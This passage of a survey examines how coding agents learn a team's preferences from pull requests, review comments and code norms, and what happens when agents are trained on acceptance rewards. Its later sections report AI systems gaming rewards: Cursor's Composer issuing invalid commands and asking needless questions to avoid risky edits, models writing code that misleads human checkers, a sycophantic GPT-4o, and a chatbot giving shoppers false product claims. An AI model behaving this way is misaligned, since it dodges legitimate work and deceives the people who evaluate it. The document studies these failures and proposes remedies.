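Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked with the poorest of these kinds of evidence, choices without reasons. Their data were pairs of chatbot answers, with a label showing which answer someone preferred. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse problem is to recover such a list from the judgements:

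choose c to maximise agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here c is the constitution, p stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) stands for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c.

The algorithm has five steps. A language model looks at the pairs one at a time and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The program groups similar principles, then keeps one from each group. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. Finally, the program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the best n.

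A language model can often guess what people prefer without seeing any labels, so a high score alone is weak evidence that it learned from them. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the labels in a set of human judgements. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% on pairs it had not seen. The constitution must have carried information from the labels, because the model's default judgements mostly disagreed with them.

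A principle can fit the choices without being anyone's reason for them. On one large set of chatbot comparisons, "prefer the overly lengthy answer" matched 57% of the choices it applied to, though few people would knowingly choose by that standard. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, just as 64 rules fit the small-device team's eight decisions. In the first step, the model has to explain every choice, so with pull requests it would invent a reason even for rejecting a duplicate that maintainers closed only because it arrived second. Testing would remove many invented principles, but not those that happened to fit other decisions.

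Even a good list of principles leaves some decisions open. Suppose the small-device team approves three principles: avoid new dependencies, keep the installed library small, and prefer changes that remove code. A contributor then offers to replace 200 kilobytes of the team's code with a 10-kilobyte package. The change violates the first principle but satisfies the other two. The team would accept it if it went with the majority of the principles, but reject it if it followed the one with the best past record and that was the principle about dependencies.

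*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying a list of principles, using three sets of chatbot comparisons and six language models. A model that read the whole list made the same choice as a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. The model matched people's choices in 64.5% of cases, and the majority vote matched them in 60.7%. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore have come from its own unwritten judgement about which principles mattered.

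Clifford and colleagues then rewrote weak principles using examples of where those principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and their accuracy became nearly equal. The wording still meant different things to different models. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted the same way about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model asked twice. A team that switches to a new agent could therefore get different decisions from the same list of rules.

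### Lessons from accepted changes

An accepted change shows what the team was willing to merge, in full detail. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, have a coding agent learn from such changes in roughly the way a new employee might, by attempting old tasks and checking the answers. The agent repeats three steps for each past change:

1. It receives the code as it stood before the change, a description of the task and its current document of lessons. It writes its own version without seeing the accepted one.
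2. It then sees the accepted change and compares the two versions, looking at which files they edit, how they solve the problem, which of the project's own functions they use and how they are written.
3. It updates the document by adding new lessons, revising incomplete ones and retiring those that the accepted change contradicts.

Given the date-format task, an agent might use an outside package, discover that the team had merged forty lines of plain code, and write "avoid new packages for small features". The agent's own attempt provides the contrast that a rejected request might otherwise provide. Li and colleagues used no rejected changes. But nobody on the team has judged the agent's attempt, and if the maintainers would have been just as happy with it, the lesson turns one contributor's choice into a convention.

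The researchers tested the method on a private repository of software for training AI models, in which experts had reviewed every change. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, learned from 24 changes and then attempted 7 later tasks. A second agent attempted the same tasks without the lessons. The researchers varied whether the agent studied past changes one after another or in parallel, with the lessons merged afterwards. They also varied whether it used all 24 changes or only those in the same category as the test task, such as concurrency or architecture.

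File overlap is the number of files that appear in both the agent's change and the accepted one, divided by the number that appear in either. Excess length is how much longer the agent's change is than the accepted one, divided by the length of the accepted one, so 0.69 means the agent's change is 69% longer.

| How the agent learned | File overlap, with and without lessons | Excess length, with and without lessons |
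|---|---|---|
| One after another, all changes | 80%, 61% | 0.69, 1.59 |
| In parallel, all changes | 81%, 72% | 0.80, 1.06 |
| In parallel, same category | 80%, 68% | 0.62, 0.88 |
| One after another, same category | 71%, 71% | 1.22, 1.13 |

The first row looks impressive partly because the agent without lessons did unusually badly there. It attempted the same seven tasks in every setting, yet its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72% and its excess length from 0.88 to 1.59. Averaged over the four settings, overlap was 78% with lessons and 68% without, and excess length was 0.83 with lessons and 1.17 without. With only seven tasks, a single one can also change the results substantially. On one task, the agent with lessons edited exactly the right file while the other agent edited an unrelated one, a difference that moves a seven-task average by 14 percentage points.

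Two language models also judged the changes in pairs. Li and colleagues give detailed results for the setting in the third row, where the agent with lessons won 50% of the comparisons on similarity to the accepted solution's logic, lost 25%, and tied the rest. On code style, it won 27% and lost 38%. The lessons seem to have helped the agent find the right place to make changes and reuse existing code, but not match the project's style. Style may be hard to put into a lesson, or the agent may already pick up as much of it as it can from the surrounding code.

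In the last setting, the agent with lessons wrote slightly longer changes and won only 26% of comparisons under one judge and 46% under the other. Dividing 24 changes among seven categories leaves three or four for each, which may be too few to learn from one after another. But learning in parallel worked well with the same few changes, so seven tasks may be too few to draw a conclusion.

Song, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Dreaming*, later compared Learning to Commit with their own system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests. Learning to Commit solved 72% of the problems, while the same agent without lessons solved 83%. But Learning to Commit had the highest score for alignment with the project's history, 0.49 against 0.38 for the agent without lessons. These results may understate the method's performance, since they come from the developers of a competing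 system. Still, they suggest that lessons can make an agent's code resemble a project's past work without making it more likely to pass the tests.

### Rules from review comments

A review comment can point to knowledge that isn't obvious from the label or the merged code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a reviewer who told an agent that people more commonly used a different function, which was already defined in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag checked 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests against the code in 2,034 repositories, and 6.5% named something that existed outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic check misses many references. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in a repository.

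Most review comments shouldn't become rules, so each system needs a way to choose among them. Qodo's *Codify What Your Best Reviewers Already Know with Rule Miner* describes a tool that looks for cases where a reviewer objected to something and the author agreed and fixed it. The tool proposes a rule when the same pattern recurs across pull requests. Kodus, which makes another review tool, uses reviewers' comments of more than 100 characters and ignores those by bots. A team can also exclude particular reviewers, which would help if a reviewer's comments reflected personal taste more than the team's.

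In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) turn every accepted comment into a permanent rule, which the agent checks before it submits new code. They have used the method on a platform of more than 35 services. The rules keep accumulating unless somebody removes some, and even a comment about one unusual case becomes a standing instruction. They leave for future work a controlled comparison with agents that have no such rules and automatic detection of contradictory rules.

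A more informative filter checks whether a general language model would have made the comment anyway. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, use this test in Kleene, the review system they built at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Kleene first discards comments that seem trivial or too specific. For each remaining comment, a model then reviews the code change up to three times without seeing the comment. If the model never raises the same point, another model drafts a rule from the comment.

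According to the company's records, the model failed to raise the reviewer's point in 627 of 974 cases. It raised the point without a rule in the other third, where the comments presumably concerned good engineering in general. The filter separates what a team adds to common practice from what any capable reviewer would notice. But a stronger model would probably leave fewer comments that need rules, and a comment can also pass the filter because it was eccentric or wrong.

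The finished rules contained much that the reviewers had not written. Asada and colleagues examined 56 clauses, from 12 rules, that later comments had cited as reasons. Only 2 appeared explicitly in the original discussion, 38 extended something a reviewer had said, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. In one case, a reviewer had asked for limits on the number of items in a list, and the finished rule also included an explanation about slow responses and denial-of-service attacks. Two months later, Kleene used that explanation to object to a notification sent inside a loop.

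A maintainer who reads the rule can't tell which parts came from a colleague and which a model added. The additions may be good engineering, and may even be what the reviewer had in mind. But the small-device team's "please don't add a package for this" might become a rule about security risks in outside code. An agent following that rule would accept any package with a good security record, however large.

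To test whether the rewriting helps, Asada and colleagues created 20 code changes based on five rules. Ten contained a problem the reviewer should report. In another five, an exception in the rule applied, so the reviewer should not ask for the change the rule normally requires. The same model reviewed all 20 changes under three conditions: with no guidance, with the original discussion, and with the extracted rule.

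| What the model received | Problems reported, out of 10 | Demands despite an exception, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3 | 1 |
| Original discussion | 8 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 |

The original discussion accounted for most of the improvement. In one case, the discussion was a single sentence asking a colleague to write "opportunity" in full, and the model correctly applied the request to other abbreviated names. The rule's further advantage is small enough to be chance, and the researchers could see the rules when they built the test cases. If the advantage is real, it may come mostly from the rule's exceptions, which a reviewer commenting on one change has little reason to mention.

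Over 65 days in production, reviews could have used 464 of Kleene's rules. Comments cited 259 of them, and 94 rules led to at least one recorded code change. The records can't show whether the uncited rules were useless or whether no relevant code came up. A citation doesn't mean that a rule changed anything, since 45 of 79 further comments that cited the 12 rules asked for no change.

### Feedback stored in review tools

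Commercial review tools also let developers correct them directly. In an example from CodeRabbit, the tool suggests nested error handling, and a developer replies that the team prefers early returns with specific error codes because its monitoring can track them better. The tool stores this as a "learning", a sentence it will use in later reviews. In its documentation, CodeRabbit advises developers to explain why they want something, so that the tool can apply the learning to similar cases, and not to store one-off exceptions.

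A reply like this can give the reason that an accept or reject label lacks, and it takes the developer only a minute to write. But the developer writes it in response to the tool's output, so if the tool never suggests a large package, nobody has a reason to tell it about the door locks.

CodeRabbit's hosted service initially applies a learning only to the pull request where it arose. The learning becomes available for the rest of the repository only if the team merges that request. This keeps advice given during an abandoned experiment from affecting other work. But if a maintainer explains why a whole feature is unwelcome and then closes the request, the tool won't apply that explanation elsewhere unless someone enters it again.

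Anyone's comment can become a learning, and by default it takes effect without approval. Administrators can set a waiting period of up to 30 days to reject new learnings from chat before the tool approves them automatically. In private repositories, the tool also applies learnings from the whole organisation by default. The small-device team could therefore inherit a preference from colleagues who build web pages, unless it restricts the tool to learnings from its own repository. CodeRabbit recommends reviewing the list every quarter and deleting entries that no longer match current practice.

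Other tools require less from developers. Cursor's Bugbot reviews hundreds of thousands of pull requests a day and derives rules from whether developers acted on its reports. That signal is plentiful but ambiguous in the same way as a merge or rejection, since a developer may ignore a correct report for lack of time. Atlassian gives its review tool earlier pull requests and their discussions. This keeps the reviewers' own words but doesn't give the team a short list of rules to check and correct.

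### Checking a rule against the code

Many teams now write their own instructions for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of two common kinds of instruction file, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The median set of instructions is 818 words long. About 74% of the repositories with instructions have rules about code conventions and quality, and 73% have rules about building and delivering the software. Some rules conflict between projects. Of the files with rules for code review, 7.0% have a rule that reviewers should check style, and 7.7% have a rule that they should not nitpick about it. An agent could not work out which kind of project it was working on from general knowledge of good practice.

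Guides are incomplete, and they can be vague about where a rule applies. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built RepoNorm to find rules in both documents and code and to check each one before an agent uses it. They represent a norm, their word for such a rule, by four parts:

n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the required behaviour, s the files it covers, c the condition under which it applies, and e any exception. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", RepoNorm would set r to "use pytest" (pytest is a testing tool), s to the test folder, and c to adding a new test, and would leave e empty. A version that also required converting old tests would fail the check, because the sentence doesn't support that requirement.

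This format can record distinctions that a flat list of principles loses. The small-device team could write "no new dependencies, except where one replaces a larger amount of our own code", which would settle the case of the 10-kilobyte package. But RepoNorm would need evidence of that exception, and the team may never have faced a case where it applied.

To find unwritten norms, RepoNorm starts from patterns in the current code. Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, has many small functions called filters. RepoNorm might detect that two of them, *first* and *random*, return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. It then proposes that every filter that turns a list into a single value should do the same.

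RepoNorm then looks for counterexamples. It lists the functions in the file and labels those it inspects as supporting the norm, contradicting it, falling outside it or unclear. The filters *last*, *min* and *max* support it. But for an empty list, *sum* returns its starting value, normally zero, and *join* returns an empty piece of text. RepoNorm therefore narrows the norm to filters that pick one element from a list. Because *min* and *max* share the same underlying code, it doesn't count their agreement as two independent decisions by Jinja's programmers.

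He and colleagues use history only as supporting evidence. It cannot establish or refute a norm alone, which guards against adopting conventions that the team has since abandoned. In the Jinja case, RepoNorm can search for an earlier reorganisation of the code and find that the programmers kept the behaviour when they moved one version of *first*, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was an accident. An old change can also raise a doubt, and RepoNorm then rechecks the current code.

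RepoNorm was tested on 121 programming tasks from six Python repositories, using 160 separately collected norms as the standard. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of three models.

| Measure | Without guidance | With RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with norms the task did not mention | 52.1% | 61.3% |
| Compliance on tests, documentation, change logs, comments, style and typing | 33.8% | 49.2% |
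| Compliance on how the software behaves | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests and all norms | 3.3% | 8.3% |

The last row shows a rise from 4 tasks to 10. Its p-value was 0.031 before correction for 12 comparisons and 0.375 afterwards, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The gain on unmentioned norms is better supported, and the other two models also improved. Agents tend to miss such norms without guidance. For example, Qwen, one of those two models, extended a Jinja filter and passed all 171 functional checks but did not add the change log entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires.

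He and colleagues did not test the written sources and the code patterns separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The table hints that the written sources contributed more, since nearly all of the gain was in norms about accompanying work, such as tests and change-log entries, which guides often state outright. Norms about behaviour, which RepoNorm more often has to infer from code, showed no clear gain, but agents already followed about 96% of them.

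Agents with RepoNorm's guidance also used about a third more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from experience, recommends separating the value of stored knowledge from the effect of extra searching. As a partial check, He and colleagues gave agents automatically written documentation of the repository instead of the norms. Those agents used 13% more tokens than agents without guidance, but their overall compliance hardly changed, so the content of the norms probably mattered, not just having more to read.

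RepoNorm accepted entries cautiously. In a sample of 300 entries from its lists, 86% were correct in every detail, but the lists fully covered only 35 of the 160 standard norms (22%). When a second model reviewed the uncertain candidates and approved more of them, coverage rose to 53% and the share of correct entries fell to 75%. A team has to choose between missing many of its conventions and reading through more mistakes. All 160 norms left evidence in a repository's documents, settings, code or tests, so the test doesn't measure how RepoNorm would handle a wish that appears in none of them.

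### Learning from rejections

The systems described so far learn almost entirely from what teams accepted. RepoNorm reads the current code and its history, which contain merged work. Learning to Commit uses accepted changes, Qodo looks for objections that the author resolved, and Kleene takes its comments from merged requests. If the small-device team rejected an idea outright, none of these methods would record the rejection.

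Song and colleagues' Skill Dreaming system comes closest to using failures. For each new task, it retrieves earlier pull requests and labels each one usable, repairable, outdated, irrelevant or unsafe. It then reuses, repairs or rewrites them as candidate solutions and tests the results. A language model turns the successes into "skills", instructions for when and how to make a certain kind of change. Failed candidates and reviewers' corrections supply warnings.

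Most of these failures are the system's own. A failed test shows that the code was wrong, whereas a maintainer may reject a working feature because it doesn't belong in the library. The system can learn to avoid failing tests without learning anything about which working features a maintainer would reject.

With Claude Opus 5, Skill Dreaming raised the share of solved problems from 79% to 88% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. In a separate comparison, skills based only on successful requests gave a success rate of 0.84, skills based only on review discussions gave 0.83, and the full system, which combines several sources, reached 0.89. The sources seem to complement one another, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of failures, let alone maintainers' refusals. All of these scores measure whether the code works, so they don't show whether a maintainer would have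 wanted it.

Skill Dreaming can handle abandoned policies by marking a skill as replaced while keeping the old version and its sources on file. If the small-device team moved to larger devices, the system could retire a skill about package size and keep one about licences active. In one test, the full system had a success rate of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for a version that only added skills. But a version that could revise skills without resolving conflicts or replacing outdated ones scored 0.78, so careless revision may be worse than none.

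Nakashima and colleagues found that most rejected requests were rejected without a stated reason, which is one obstacle to learning from them. A language model asked to write a rule from such a request would have to guess the reason, and its guess would look as authoritative as a rule based on a maintainer's own words.

Some rejected requests can be compared with a merged one, as with the small-device team's two date-format requests. A system could pair the two and study a version that the team actually turned down, whereas Learning to Commit has only the agent's own attempt. Such pairs may be common, since duplicates account for many rejections, but the team may often have chosen the merged request only because it came first. A maintainer would need to confirm that the difference between the two versions mattered before the system wrote a rule.

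## Training an agent to be accepted

Systems that write rules from a team's history give a model text to follow and leave the model itself unchanged. A developer can also train the model on the decisions, using reinforcement learning. The model tries something and receives a number, called a reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The simplest reward for a pull request is

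r = 1 if the team accepts it, and r = 0 if the team rejects it

The average reward is then the agent's acceptance rate. If a predictor relies on a misleading pattern, it only makes bad forecasts, but an agent trained this way will change what it submits to fit the pattern.

### Three ways to earn more

Suppose an agent sends the small-device team 50 documentation fixes and 50 new features. The team accepts 95% of the fixes and 65% of the features, for an average reward of 0.80. Three different changes would each raise it to 0.90:

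| Change in behaviour | Documentation fixes | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 95% accepted | 50, 65% accepted | 0.80 |
| The agent writes features that fit on the devices | 50, 95% accepted | 50, 85% accepted | 0.90 |
| The agent mostly submits safe changes | 83, 95% accepted | 17, 65% accepted | 0.90 |
| The agent makes the same features look better | 50, 95% accepted | 50, 85% accepted | 0.90 |

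Only the first change clearly helps the team. With the second, the team gets 11 new features instead of about 32. With the third, it merges code it would otherwise have rejected. Since all three earn the same reward, training will favour whichever is easiest for the model to learn. An agent that works on assigned tasks can't choose to write more documentation, but it can do only the easy half of a task.

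Adding up the rewards instead of averaging them creates a different problem. The agent then loses nothing when a proposal is rejected, so a hundred weak proposals with a 5% chance of acceptance each earn the same expected reward as five certain ones. The reward doesn't account for the time reviewers spend on the 95 or so they reject.

### Longer descriptions, same code

Pansuriya and colleagues found that the lengths of a request's description and title were among the leading predictors of acceptance. A predictor might, for example, add 0.3 to the log odds of acceptance each time the description doubles in length. If it gives a change with a 50-word description an 80% chance, the agent can raise that to 91% by expanding the description to 400 words, which is three doublings, without changing the code.

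Whether long descriptions would raise the agent's reward depends on where the reward comes from. Maintainers can't judge the thousands of attempts that training requires, so a developer may use a predictor in their place. The agent would then get the extra 0.11 whatever the maintainers thought of long descriptions. With maintainers making each decision themselves, the agent would gain only if the length persuaded them.

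This risk is inferred from a correlation, since Pansuriya and colleagues did not train an agent or lengthen any descriptions. Careful authors may write both better code and fuller descriptions. Other evidence is mixed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues, in which projects merged pull requests with Copilot-written descriptions more often and reviewed them faster. But Qi and colleagues found no clear link of this kind among performance fixes. A predictor could also learn to prefer short descriptions, because Codex writes short ones and has a high acceptance rate. The agent might then leave out information that reviewers need.

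### Cursor's Tab model

The best-documented use of acceptance as a reward is in Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

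They wanted the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size.

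The same design works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The plain reward of 1 or 0 sets t to zero, so it encourages hopeless proposals. For pull requests, t could represent the reviewer's time. If a review takes 20 minutes and a merged change saves the team 100 minutes, a change is worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance is above 20%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept 30 of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement came mostly from showing fewer suggestions, which helps when each unwanted one interrupts someone. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the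 accepted code was better.

A press of the Tab key is also a clearer signal than a merge. The programmer knows what they are trying to write and judges a few lines within seconds. A merge may come days later from someone else, and is a single decision on hundreds of lines. Few teams have enough merges to train a model on, so a model developer would have to combine many teams' decisions.

GitHub has reported a drawback of this reward. According to its *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot's code suggestions for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

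A developer who tests a model by the measure used to train it may miss such problems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains on programmers' accept and reject actions, and releases a new model only after comparing its acceptance rate with the old model's. A model that had learned to propose only trivial edits would easily pass that comparison.

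### An agent that stopped making risky edits

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits whole files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor can release a new version every five hours, with rewards based on how users respond. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

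Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during training. Cursor at first discarded cases where the agent issued an invalid command, for example when trying to read a file, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The second was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

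This is the strongest evidence that the second behaviour in the table, submitting only safe changes, can emerge. It also complicates the advice that an agent should ask when it is unsure what a team wants. A question about the size limit on door locks is useful if the answer changes the code. But an agent trained on acceptance may ask the same question only to avoid a task it expects to fail, and a reader couldn't tell from a single conversation why it asked.

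### Imitating merged pull requests

A model can also learn from acceptance without receiving a reward. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce changes that projects had merged. They began with 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub. Their method, Clean-PR, removes unmerged pull requests, those written by bots and those that changed no core source code. It also checks that it can reconstruct each remaining change exactly. After further limits on size and on the number of pull requests per repository, about 2 million remained.

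Training on accepted changes, as Clean-PR does, is closely related to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each action's influence on the model is multiplied by its reward, so the model learns only from accepted changes. The difference is that Clean-PR's examples come mainly from people, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. A model that imitates people can pick up their habits, but it isn't searching for new ways to get changes accepted.

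The model trained with Clean-PR solved 30.6% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.3% for the standard version of the same 32-billion-parameter model. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set, it solved 24.3%, compared with 10.7%. The two models also differed in later training, but that training without the pull requests gave 17.6% on Verified and 11.3% on Lite, so the pull requests seem to account for nearly all of the gain.

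Like Skill Dreaming's scores, these measure only whether code passes tests. The 2 million requests came from 45,267 repositories, an average of about 45 each, so they are better suited to learning how to edit code in general than to learning what one team wants. Zhu and colleagues discard unmerged requests as noise, so they also lose any genuine objections among them. The merged requests they keep may include many that nobody reviewed.

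Stated intent helped in one of their comparisons. Many descriptions refer to an issue only by number, so the researchers added the text of that issue to the training examples. In a version trained only on Python code, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.7% to 27.8%.

### What maintainers notice that tests miss

Developers more often reward coding models for passing tests than for having their changes accepted. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning methods, recommends tests as the main reward for fixing reported issues whenever tests are available, with learned preferences used only to supplement them. Tests return results in minutes, and a training run can repeat them many thousands of times.

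METR measured how much this reward leaves out. It had maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, without telling them who had written the changes. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have merged only about half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

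METR adjusted each model's merge rate by dividing it by 68%, the rate at which the same maintainers accepted human changes that had already been merged. A model with a merge rate of 34% would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their merge scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these faults. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. Accept and reject decisions therefore contain information about both faults that the tests missed and what the team wants.

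METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. All five models are now old. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the 43 may reflect one person's strictness.

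A reward based on tests can also be gamed. For *Composer 2.5*, Cursor created training tasks by deleting features from working code, asking the model to rebuild them and using the existing tests as the reward. The company reports that large-scale training on such artificial tasks led to unexpected reward hacking, where the model found ways to score well without doing the intended work.

### More approval without more correctness

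In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval makes people worse at judging its work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to imitate people's ratings, then rewards a second model for scoring well with the first. The researchers had too few human ratings to do this in their programming experiment. They had noticed that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

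Ten students with programming experience then had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs the model wrote after training, but those programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. The wrong programs had become harder to read and passed the students' own tests more often. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, correctness improved and its wrong programs misled people much less often.

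Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They mainly examined a second experiment, in which a model answered questions about stories. In more than 85% of cases, the code had cut the story so short that the model could not have known the answer, and the model that gave the rewards did not see the stories. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

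Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but found that its code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The experiment still illustrates how a model can learn to pass a weak check, but is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback.

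In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew one such product, a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

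*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating. When it advised shoppers in a test, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements than before RLHF.

A busy maintainer is like the students with ten minutes. If she checks only whether the tests pass and the description sounds sensible, training on her approvals will favour changes that pass those two checks. She might reject a bad change if she had an hour to read it, but the agent would rarely face that kind of review.

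### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to delay the reward until the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. One model falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K screen resolution she needed. When the shoppers saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating the advice, both their satisfaction and the value of their purchases rose. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

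For code, the delayed signal could be whether the team later reverts (undoes) a merge. Suppose an agent submits 80 good changes and 20 flawed ones. With short descriptions, the team merges 76 of the good changes and 4 of the flawed ones. With long, persuasive descriptions, it merges 77 and 14. The agent earns 1 for each merge and loses 3 for each later revert:

| Share of flawed merges the team reverts | Total reward, short descriptions | Total reward, long descriptions |
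|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 91 |
| A quarter | 77 | 80.5 |
| Half | 74 | 70 |

Persuasion stops increasing the agent's reward only if the team finds and reverts more than about 37% of the flawed merges. A crash on the door locks would probably lead to a revert within days, but an unnecessary feature might stay in the library for years because nobody bothers to remove it.

Waiting also means training on older data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues want their data to come from the model they are currently training, because older data makes learning harder and increases the risk of overdoing a behaviour. With a new version every five hours, a change reverted after 90 days would have come from a model about 430 versions old.

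### Audits and reasons

A team can look for faults before they appear by thoroughly examining a few merged changes chosen at random. Qi and colleagues did something similar when they ran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. An agent trained with a reward for merging would have received the same reward for all 30.

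If the team audits one merge in twenty, it can make the penalty for each flaw twenty times as large. The average penalty is then the same as if the team audited every merge, although individual rewards vary much more. The auditor should judge the code before reading the agent's description, since a persuasive description could mislead her too. The audit also has to affect the reward or the decision to release a model. OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong, but their doubts did not stop the release.

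A reward can also include the reasons for a decision. If a maintainer rejects a feature because its package is too large, a single reward of zero penalises the whole change, including the parts she liked. Separate scores for size, tests and design would identify what the agent should fix. Peralta and colleagues reach a related conclusion about evaluation, that a pull request's outcome is not enough to judge an agent's performance.

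*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows what detailed criteria might look like. FrontierCode is a benchmark, not a training reward, from Cognition, the company behind Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion they marked as a blocker. Otherwise, the remaining criteria, such as readability, add to its score.

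In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of multi-line warnings through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The result looked the same to users, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, those remaining lines would still go to the old place. A test of the program's output would have missed this problem, but the maintainer had made it a blocker.

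A bad solution can also pass detailed criteria, so each maintainer tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad one. They also wrote valid solutions of a different kind, to check that the criteria did not reject good work. The small-device team could do the same with a rule that no change may add more than 500 KB to the installed library. A programmer could satisfy that rule by having the library download a two-megabyte file the first time it runs, which would still fill the door lock's storage. The team would then know to limit the total storage instead. However, FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, far more than a team could spend on an ordinary pull request.

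## What is lost when intent is inferred instead of stated

Few teams can spend 40 hours writing down what they want from a single change. If they write nothing, an agent has to work it out from the code and its history. The agent can infer the wrong thing when the team wants something its past work doesn't show.

### Existing code and written rules

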